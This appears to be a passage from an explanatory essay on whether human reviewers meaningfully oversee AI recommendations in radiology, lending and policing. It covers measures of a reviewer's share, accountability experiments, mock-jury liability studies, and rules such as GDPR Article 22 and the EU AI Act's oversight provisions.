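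Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A well-designed emergency brake could meet both while nobody is watching, whereas a radiologist who accepts every label without reading it does not help a system meet either. The account therefore explains why adding a reviewer may not add control. It is less helpful when people's reasons conflict, because someone still has to decide whose reasons the system should track. For example, a bank may want its lending agent to ignore irregular income, while an applicant may want it to count a yearly bonus.

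### Measuring the reviewer's share

The two conditions do not show how much difference a reviewer makes. Douer and Meyer propose a measure based on information theory. If Y is the machine's information and Z is the final action, the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the action, or how uncertain someone would be about it without any information. In bits, it is −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once someone knows the machine's information.

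Suppose a system labels half of all scans "abnormal" and half "clear", and a radiologist follows both labels equally often. H(Z) is then 1. If the radiologist follows 90% of the labels, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47.

| Share of labels followed | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 0% (always does the opposite) | 0 |

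Someone who always does the opposite of the label is as predictable from it as someone who always follows it, which explains the odd-looking last row.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found that the model's predictions correlated strongly with how people behaved and with how much they thought they had contributed. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) compared users with onlookers. In each of 30 pairs of students, one student judged whether items were defective, with help from an automated aid, while the other watched. The study used two aids, one much better than a person at the task and one about as good.

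| | Accurate aid | Weaker aid |
|---|---|---|
| Human share with ideal use | 12% | 69% |
| Actual human share | 49% | 81% |
| Users' rating of their own share (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Observers' rating of the user's share (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Observers gave users of the accurate aid more responsibility than the users gave themselves, and did not take enough account of how good the aid was. With the weaker aid, observers gave users slightly less responsibility than the users gave themselves, so they did not overrate the user's share in general. The ratings and percentages are on different scales, so the experiment cannot show exactly who was right. But in an earlier study of a factory control room, which Douer and Meyer mention, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified.

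The measure is a poor guide to blame, or even to how useful a reviewer is. Suppose the system gets 1% of labels wrong, and a careful radiologist catches every error and accepts the rest. This radiologist follows 99% of the labels and scores only 0.08. A colleague who never looks at the scans but overrides 1% of labels at random gets the same score, and one who decides every scan by coin toss scores 1. In the experiment, too, users of the accurate aid had a larger share than they should have because they relied on it too little.

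Douer and Meyer intend the measure as an average for comparing designs, and a hospital can use it to detect that its reviewers hardly affect what happens. Blame depends on whether a particular reviewer took enough care in a particular case, which the measure cannot show.

### Three hard cases

A bank expects a credit officer to process 240 applications in an eight-hour day, but reading one properly takes ten minutes, so the officer can read only 48. Without reading the file, the officer approves a machine's recommendation to refuse an application, and the refusal is plainly wrong. The manager who set the quota deserves most of the blame, because no officer could have met it by reviewing properly. But if the form includes the statement "I have reviewed this application", the officer has also told the applicant something false. The officer is less to blame for that if they could not have complained,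 or marked the file as unread, without losing their job. An officer who had time to read the file but didn't would have no such excuse.

A reasoned override can also turn out badly. Suppose software labels a brain scan "abnormal", but the radiologist finds the same bright spot on a scan from three years earlier and concludes that it is a harmless calcium deposit. The patient turns out to have a bleed. If such conclusions are right 97% of the time, the override was still justified, even if a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a needless follow-up. At that ratio, overriding the label is justified when the spot is more than about 95% likely to be harmless.

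The radiologist is not to blame, because the decision was as good as the 97 that turned out well. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault and feels a kind of regret that a bystander would not. The radiologist may feel the same and should be willing to explain the decision to the family. The radiologist would have deserved blame for overriding the label without opening the earlier scan, even though the result would have been the same. A careless override that happens to save a patient deserves little praise.

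The remaining case is a wrong output that no reviewer could have caught. Software labels a scan "clear" although it contains a bleed too faint for any radiologist to see, and nothing else about the patient suggests one. The radiologist who accepts the label is not to blame, though people might blame them anyway. A study of car crashes states its finding in its title, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*.

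The provider is to blame if it never tested the software on faint bleeds, and the hospital is to blame if it ignored reports of similar errors. If both took proper care and the software misses fewer bleeds than radiologists do without it, nobody is to blame. The same responsibility gap exists without software, since a radiologist working alone would also have missed the bleed without being at fault. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. The hospital still owes the family an explanation. If it knew that radiologists could not see such bleeds but told patients that a radiologist would catch the software's mistakes, it is to blame for misleading them.

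## What being held accountable does to decisions

People think about blame before they act. A radiologist who may have to explain a decision to a manager or a court has a reason to check the patient's earlier scans, but also a reason to choose whatever will be easiest to defend. Accountability could therefore improve review or distort it.

Skitka's simulated flights gave some evidence that people make more errors with an automated aid when they feel less responsible for the result. Other experiments have tested this by making some people accountable in advance.

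### Outcomes and process

An organisation can hold a reviewer accountable for how decisions turn out (outcome accountability) or for how the reviewer reached them (process accountability). A hospital using outcome accountability would count the bleeds a radiologist missed, while one using process accountability would ask whether the radiologist had compared the images with earlier scans and why they overrode the AI each time.

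Much of what researchers know about how accountability affects decisions comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who studied people making judgements without help from machines. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) reports that people who know in advance that they must justify a judgement search for information more carefully and think more self-critically. They are also less overconfident and less swayed by whatever they learned first.

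Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, argued that people who know what their audience wants take the easier option of fitting their account to the audience instead of trying to be accurate.

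Most researchers have preferred process accountability to outcome accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people accountable for outcomes thought in less complex ways and became more committed to failing projects they had already spent money on. Demanding results does not tell people how to achieve them, and one earlier paper compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

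But those experiments were mostly single sessions on tasks with a known best method. Chang and colleagues tested both kinds of accountability over ten months, in a tournament where 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave everyone the same training, then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, process or both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's written reasons.

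Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. Someone who gives one of two outcomes a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50–50 guess scores 0.5.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent probability given to what happened (two outcomes) |
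|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.28 | 63% |
| Both | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, though the differences were modest. Process accountability produced explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members also received no training or feedback, and the researchers had not assigned them at random from the same pool.

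Reviewers seldom work under the conditions that made outcome accountability succeed in the tournament. Forecasters learned the result of a question about three times a month and were scored on many questions, so good and bad luck tended to cancel out. Suppose a radiologist overrides "abnormal" labels for a reason that is right 97% of the time. A hospital that scores 100 such overrides will see that the radiologist's judgement is good, but if it investigates only the three missed bleeds, it will see only that the radiologist ignored three correct warnings.

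If a credit officer overrides an AI's recommendation to refuse a loan and the borrower defaults, the bank records the loss, but if the officer follows a mistaken recommendation to refuse, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid. Holding officers accountable for the outcomes the bank can see would therefore discourage them from overriding recommended refusals, even when they have good reasons to.

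### Tests with automated aids

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce the errors they had found in their earlier flight simulations. Students again flew with an automated aid that could fail. The researchers held some students accountable for accuracy, speed or overall performance, and did not hold others accountable. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the accountable students had to justify their strategies and results, so the experiment combined process and outcome accountability.

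Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu report that students who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable, but they report no such benefit from accountability for speed. Students who checked the aid more often made fewer errors, and checking did not noticeably slow their responses. Cummings adds that overall performance improved, so the students do not seem to have avoided the aid's errors by rejecting its good advice.

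The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are held accountable for. A bank that tells credit officers to review carefully but judges them on how many applications they process per day holds them accountable for speed.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

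Airline pilots responded differently. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers put them through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers told some pilots that they would monitor and evaluate their use of the automation and ask them to justify it in an interview. They told the others that the computer collecting the data had broken down, and made this convincing by switching off the monitors at the observation station and pointing the video camera away from the pilots.

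These preparations made no significant difference to performance. However, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have caused the checking, but a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check, and pilots who remembered checking carefully may have concluded that they had felt accountable.

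The pilots also tended to "remember" signs they had expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for process accountability, because a reviewer who explains a decision afterwards may sincerely describe evidence that did not exist. Notes made at the time of the decision would be more reliable.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared two instructions given to participants who selected job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some participants received general information about the system, some were told that it could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to verify the recommendations more thoroughly, but the reminder of their responsibility did not. Participants who verified more also selected more suitable applicants, but this correlation does not prove that the warning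 improved their choices.

### Why accountability helped some people and not others

Telling people that they are responsible does not make them accountable. The students in the 2000 experiment expected to justify their decisions, while Kupfer's participants were only told that they were responsible. A statement on a form that "the final decision is yours" resembles Kupfer's instruction and may have as little effect.

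The pilots probably had less room to change because they had already spent years answering to an airline and a regulator, so one more interview added little. The students, flying on a personal computer, had nothing at stake until a researcher asked for a justification. Professional reviewers such as radiologists are more like the pilots, so the results from students may exaggerate how much accountability would change their decisions. However, the lack of a significant effect in one experiment does not rule out a modest one.

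People also need to know what to look for, which they can learn from a warning that the system makes errors but not from a reminder that they are responsible. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu conclude that airlines should encourage pilots to feel accountable for how they make decisions and teach them which instruments to check the automation against.

Even people who know what to check need time to check it. The gauges in the flight simulations were easy to read, which may explain why accountable students were no slower. A credit officer who has two minutes to read a file that takes ten cannot respond to accountability by reading it properly, but can still respond by making a different decision.

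Wilkins found that accountability can change behaviour without improving the overall result. In the experiment, 40 people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. Expecting an interview significantly changed how much people shared and what they and the partner each scored, but not their combined score.

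### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

A reviewer deciding which choice is easiest to defend has to guess how others will judge it. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist being sued by a patient or the patient's family. About half read about a missed brain bleed and the rest about a missed lung cancer. Within each case, the descriptions differed only in what they said about an AI system.

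AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who decided that the radiologist had not met the duty of care:

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
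| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist who had overridden a correct flag lost significantly more often than one who had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the result did not differ significantly from having no AI. Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case and, to a much lesser extent, in the cancer case.

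In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people "often fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic". But their harsher verdicts are partly reasonable. A radiologist who saw the flag had a warning that the other radiologist lacked, and ignoring a warning usually makes a mistake more blameworthy. The flag also shows that the bleed was detectable.

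Hindsight makes a missed abnormality look more obvious than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A correct AI flag points out the abnormality in advance. The jurors do not see the many other scans on which the same AI raised a false alarm.

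Telling jurors the AI's error rates corrects for some of this, but it can also mislead them. If half of the AI's flags are false, a radiologist who agrees with every flag will be wrong about half of them, so radiologists have to disagree with some. But each flag still means a 50% chance of a bleed, which is a very strong reason to look again. Jurors could easily take "50% of its flags are false" to mean that the warning was worthless.

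### Reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same group varied only the workflow. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without AI and again after seeing the flag, and found no bleed either time.

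AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single read, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read. In the earlier experiment, 56.3% sided with the patient when the radiologist didn't use AI, so reading twice seems to have removed nearly all the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

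The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants must have been judging the process. They may have seen the first reading as evidence of independent judgement, or the second as evidence that the radiologist had taken the flag seriously.

Either would be a sensible reason for leniency if reading twice made radiologists more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not help the doctors and students who classified heart sounds for Schlicker and colleagues. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading mainly because it looks careful, and the extra reading takes time from other patients. The radiology experiment did not test whether a double read would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too.

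### When following is the safer choice

Both experiments concerned a radiologist who missed something. To know whether following the AI is safer than overriding it, researchers must also ask how people judge someone who follows it and harms a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines this by repeating and extending an American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

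Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the doctor's decision harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The final sample was 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. Tacconelli and colleagues included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

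The pattern is clearest when the ratings are grouped by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

When the dose and the harm were the same, every group gave a higher average rating if the doctor had followed the AI. Among Americans, following the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. Following the AI made a significant difference among German physicians only for the nonstandard dose, and among German laypeople only for the standard dose.

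Tacconelli and colleagues see this as good news for medical AI, because fear of malpractice claims need not stop doctors from using it. But the same results give a doctor who disagrees with the AI a reason to keep quiet. The effect is fairly small, since most of these differences are under half a point and every group's average was on the favourable side of the scale. The ratings also come from only one story, and the researchers excluded about 44% of the laypeople for failing attention checks or not finishing.

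A simple calculation shows how expected blame can lead a reviewer to follow a flag against the evidence. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, given everything the reviewer has seen. Let Bₒ be the blame for overriding a right flag and B_f the blame for following a false one. Overriding exposes the reviewer to less expected blame only if

p × Bₒ < (1 − p) × B_f

The rule for minimising harm to patients has the same form, with harm in place of blame. Using the earlier ratio of 20 to 1 between the harm from a missed bleed and from a needless follow-up, overriding an "abnormal" label minimises expected harm when the chance of a bleed is below about 4.8%. But patients rarely sue over a needless follow-up. If the radiologist expects 200 times as much blame for a missed bleed as for a needless follow-up, overriding is personally safer only when the chance of a bleed is below 1 in 201,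 or about 0.5%.

In the earlier example, the bright spot that also appeared on an old scan had a 3% chance of being a bleed. Overriding the label in 100 such cases would miss three bleeds, which is as bad as 60 needless follow-ups. Following it would cause 97 needless follow-ups. Overriding is better for patients, but the radiologist is safer ordering the follow-up every time. This is defensive following, in which a reviewer accepts a recommendation despite the evidence against it because accepting is easier to defend.

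Baird describes the same incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The extra tests that result cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise healthcare costs for everyone.

Following a false flag can also do much worse harm. In the brain-bleed story, the hospital needed the scan to decide whether to give t-PA, a drug that treats strokes caused by clots but can worsen a bleed. A radiologist who deferred to a false flag would have kept the drug from a patient who might have benefited. That harm would be hard to trace to the radiologist, because strokes often leave people disabled even with treatment.

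Most of the imbalance in the calculation exists without AI. When a radiologist missed a bleed without AI, 56.3% of mock jurors already found against the radiologist, and the AI's flag multiplied that share by about 1.3. Fear of blame encourages radiologists to follow the AI mainly when it recommends the more cautious option. When the AI labels a scan "clear" and the radiologist is unsure, an unnecessary follow-up is still the safer choice, so fear of blame encourages the radiologist to override the AI.

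### Do reviewers act on this incentive?

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. A patient's lawyer could then find a flag that the radiologist rejected.

Radiologists also follow wrong AI results. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small study of lung-cancer detection on chest X-rays, radiologists without AI raised false alarms in 51.4% of cases. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the false-alarm rate rose to between 80.5% and 86.0%, depending on how the AI's results were presented and handled. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, missed findings rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%. Automation bias probably explains much of both increases.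 Defensive following would also produce more false alarms, but a radiologist who mainly feared a lawsuit would have been wary of missing a cancer.

Defensive following is still a problem for process accountability in general. Tetlock expected people to fit their account to their audience when they know its views, and a reviewer who expects managers, regulators or jurors to side with the machine is in that position. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, make a similar point about company managers, whose decisions may get worse when they anticipate what a third party prefers. To avoid this, a hospital would have to ask radiologists for reasons when they accept a recommendation as well as when they override it, because accepting is easier if only overrides require an explanation.

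### Mock verdicts and a real one

Participants in the mock-jury studies read a short description online and answered alone. Real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case together, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of an AI flag. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial. But settlements depend partly on what lawyers think a jury would do, and doctors' behaviour depends on what they expect to happen, whether or not they are right.

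The studies also asked only about the doctor's conduct. Participants could not assign part of the fault to the hospital that bought the system or the company that built it, so the results cannot show whether jurors would treat the doctor as a moral crumple zone if they could divide the blame.

A jury in Miami did have that choice in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

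The jurors mainly blamed the person supervising the system, but they also held its maker responsible. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the operator, although a criminal charge requires stronger proof than a civil claim. McGee's mistake was relying on the car too much, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a real jury would treat someone who overrode a correct warning.

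## What the law requires of the reviewer and the organisation

The jury in Miami divided the cost of a crash after it happened, but other laws apply before anything goes wrong and determine what counts as real human review of a machine's output. Data protection law has dealt with this question longest. France restricted decisions based only on automated profiles in 1978, and the EU adopted a similar rule for all its members in 1995.

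### When a decision counts as automated

The current EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal or a dismissal would normally qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

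Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a credit officer really decides each application. A bank might try to avoid the rule by paying someone to approve the system's decisions without reviewing them. European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Review must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

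The credit officer who receives 240 applications a day but has time to read only 48 would fail this test for the other 192. Any refusals among those would probably count as automated decisions, even though the officer signed each one.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the bank had made a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

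The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The judgment sets no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. The rate at which a lender follows scores would be a poor threshold, because careful and careless officers can follow them equally often. Courts therefore need evidence of what reviewers did.

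The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for such evidence in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that its employees had played more than a "purely symbolic" part. Nobody had heard the drivers' side first, and Uber had not explained what qualified the employees to judge the cases. The court also ordered both companies to explain automated systems that affected drivers' work and income, including Ola's fraud-probability scores.

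Uber had to prove that the review was real, and this is the important point for other organisations. Drivers have no way of knowing what happened inside the company's office, so requiring them to prove that the review was not real would protect very few people. However, the rulings do not bind courts outside the Netherlands.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, would go further. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and oversee it accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision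 about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

### The UK and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate most decisions with significant effects on people, even if none of the three exceptions applies. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

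The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

A British bank now has less reason to stage a sham review, because admitting that a decision is automated has milder consequences for the bank. But much of the protection comes after the decision, so it mainly helps people who have the time and confidence to object.

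California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test. Its rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it. That part applies when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. A business falls outside it only if a reviewer:

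- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- analyses the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

Without such a reviewer, the business must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out. It can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the result.

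All these tests are about the reviewer's position and conduct, and none requires evidence that the reviewer catches errors. The doctors who followed an AI's wrong advice on heart sounds might well have passed, because they listened to every recording and could reject any recommendation.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates systems that it classes as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Examples include systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

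The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
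- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A bank that buys a good scoring system but gives its officers two minutes per file would have trouble showing that it had provided the necessary support.

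Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The extra time is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as reported in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

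Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess loan applicants. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices. Until December 2027, a European loan applicant who suspects a sham review has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

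### Can a duty to be aware of a bias be enforced?

Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found almost nothing in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers chose only this one. A parliamentary opinion referred to experiments on excessive trust in AI, but the final text gives no such explanation.

They doubt that authorities could enforce the duty. Suppose a regulator suspects that a credit officer accepted a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan because of automation bias. It would have to show that the recommendation was wrong, but nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It would also have to show that the officer would have decided differently without the recommendation, and most banks have no record of what their officers would have decided alone.

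Proof of automation bias might not establish a breach by the provider, because the provider only has to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias. A paragraph in the manual might be enough. Yet reminders to verify made no difference in Skitka's flight simulations, and the physicians in Qazi's study remained vulnerable to wrong advice even after training. A provider could therefore comply without preventing any errors.

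The duty also falls only on the provider, when it should fall at least partly on the deployer. The provider controls the screen, but the deployer controls the workload, the targets and the training, which may matter more. Laux and Ruschemeier call this division a "tense asymmetry". They propose that the technical standards now being drafted for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both organisations accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

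Rules on over-reliance would be easier to enforce if they required testing how many wrong outputs reviewers catch. The test should also count false overrides, where reviewers reject correct recommendations. The Act mentions only over-reliance, so a provider could respond by making reviewers suspicious of everything, which would increase false overrides.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, the scholar who counted more than forty policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that the problem goes deeper than bad drafting. The argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

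1. Rules that require human oversight assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that people often cannot.
3. So the rules provide much less protection than they promise.
4. The promise makes flawed algorithms look safe, and governments adopt systems that they should have fixed or rejected.
5. When such a system causes harm, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the vendor or the officials who chose it.

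American states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building human review into their rules for government AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that this review becomes "procedural theater" if time pressure and productivity targets push officials to accept whatever the system produces.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a person had reviewed them. People therefore catch some errors in some conditions, but that is not enough to defend a rule that requires oversight everywhere without checking whether those conditions exist.

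Another reply is that a reviewer may be there to listen to the person affected, which has value even if it corrects few errors. This justifies giving a benefits claimant a hearing, but not telling the public that the hearing makes the algorithm safe.

The Amsterdam rulings count against the fourth premise, because the court refused to treat a token review as a real one. If courts did this regularly, organisations would find it harder to use a signature as proof of review. However, the drivers got these rulings only by suing after they had lost their accounts, and most people affected by a poor review will never go to court.

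Green's alternative would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision at all and that there is evidence people can perform the oversight the agency proposes. The public would then review this case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the agency.

A test before adoption also has limits, because reviewers may do well for a week and then stop checking after months of correct outputs. Spatola reports research in which people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers later missed even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and monitoring them once the system is in use.

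The standard of proof also has to account for the process the algorithm would replace. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, staff screened out many of the highest-risk cases. Rejecting a tool because its reviewers miss some errors could leave a worse process in place.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A regulator can fine an organisation for inadequate review, but an injured patient who wants compensation usually has to sue for negligence. The patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard of care and thereby caused the injury. That standard is roughly what a reasonably careful professional in the same field would have done. Such a professional would consider an AI's recommendation along with the other facts, but the recommendation does not set the standard.

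William Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for American doctors in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The table applies their analysis to cases where the patient was harmed.

| AI recommended | Doctor's response | Care given | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Followed | Standard | No |
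| Standard care | Rejected | Nonstandard | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Followed | Nonstandard | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Rejected | Standard | No |

Whether a doctor is liable depends only on the care given. A cautious doctor would therefore use AI to confirm standard treatment and ignore it when it suggests a better but unusual treatment. Mock jurors, however, judged doctors more favourably for following the AI even when the dose was nonstandard.

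The table is less useful for a radiologist, because no rule specifies the standard reading of an ambiguous scan. A formula from the American judge Learned Hand gives a better idea of how much checking the law expects. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Hand wrote that someone is careless if they skip a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose opening a patient's earlier scans costs $10 of a radiologist's time and prevents a $500,000 injury once in 5,000 cases. The expected loss is $100, so skipping the check is careless. If it prevented such an injury only once in 100,000 cases, the expected loss would be $5 and skipping it would be reasonable. Courts rarely have figures like these, but the formula shows why an AI's warning matters legally. A flag raises P, which makes it harder to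 excuse skipping a second look.

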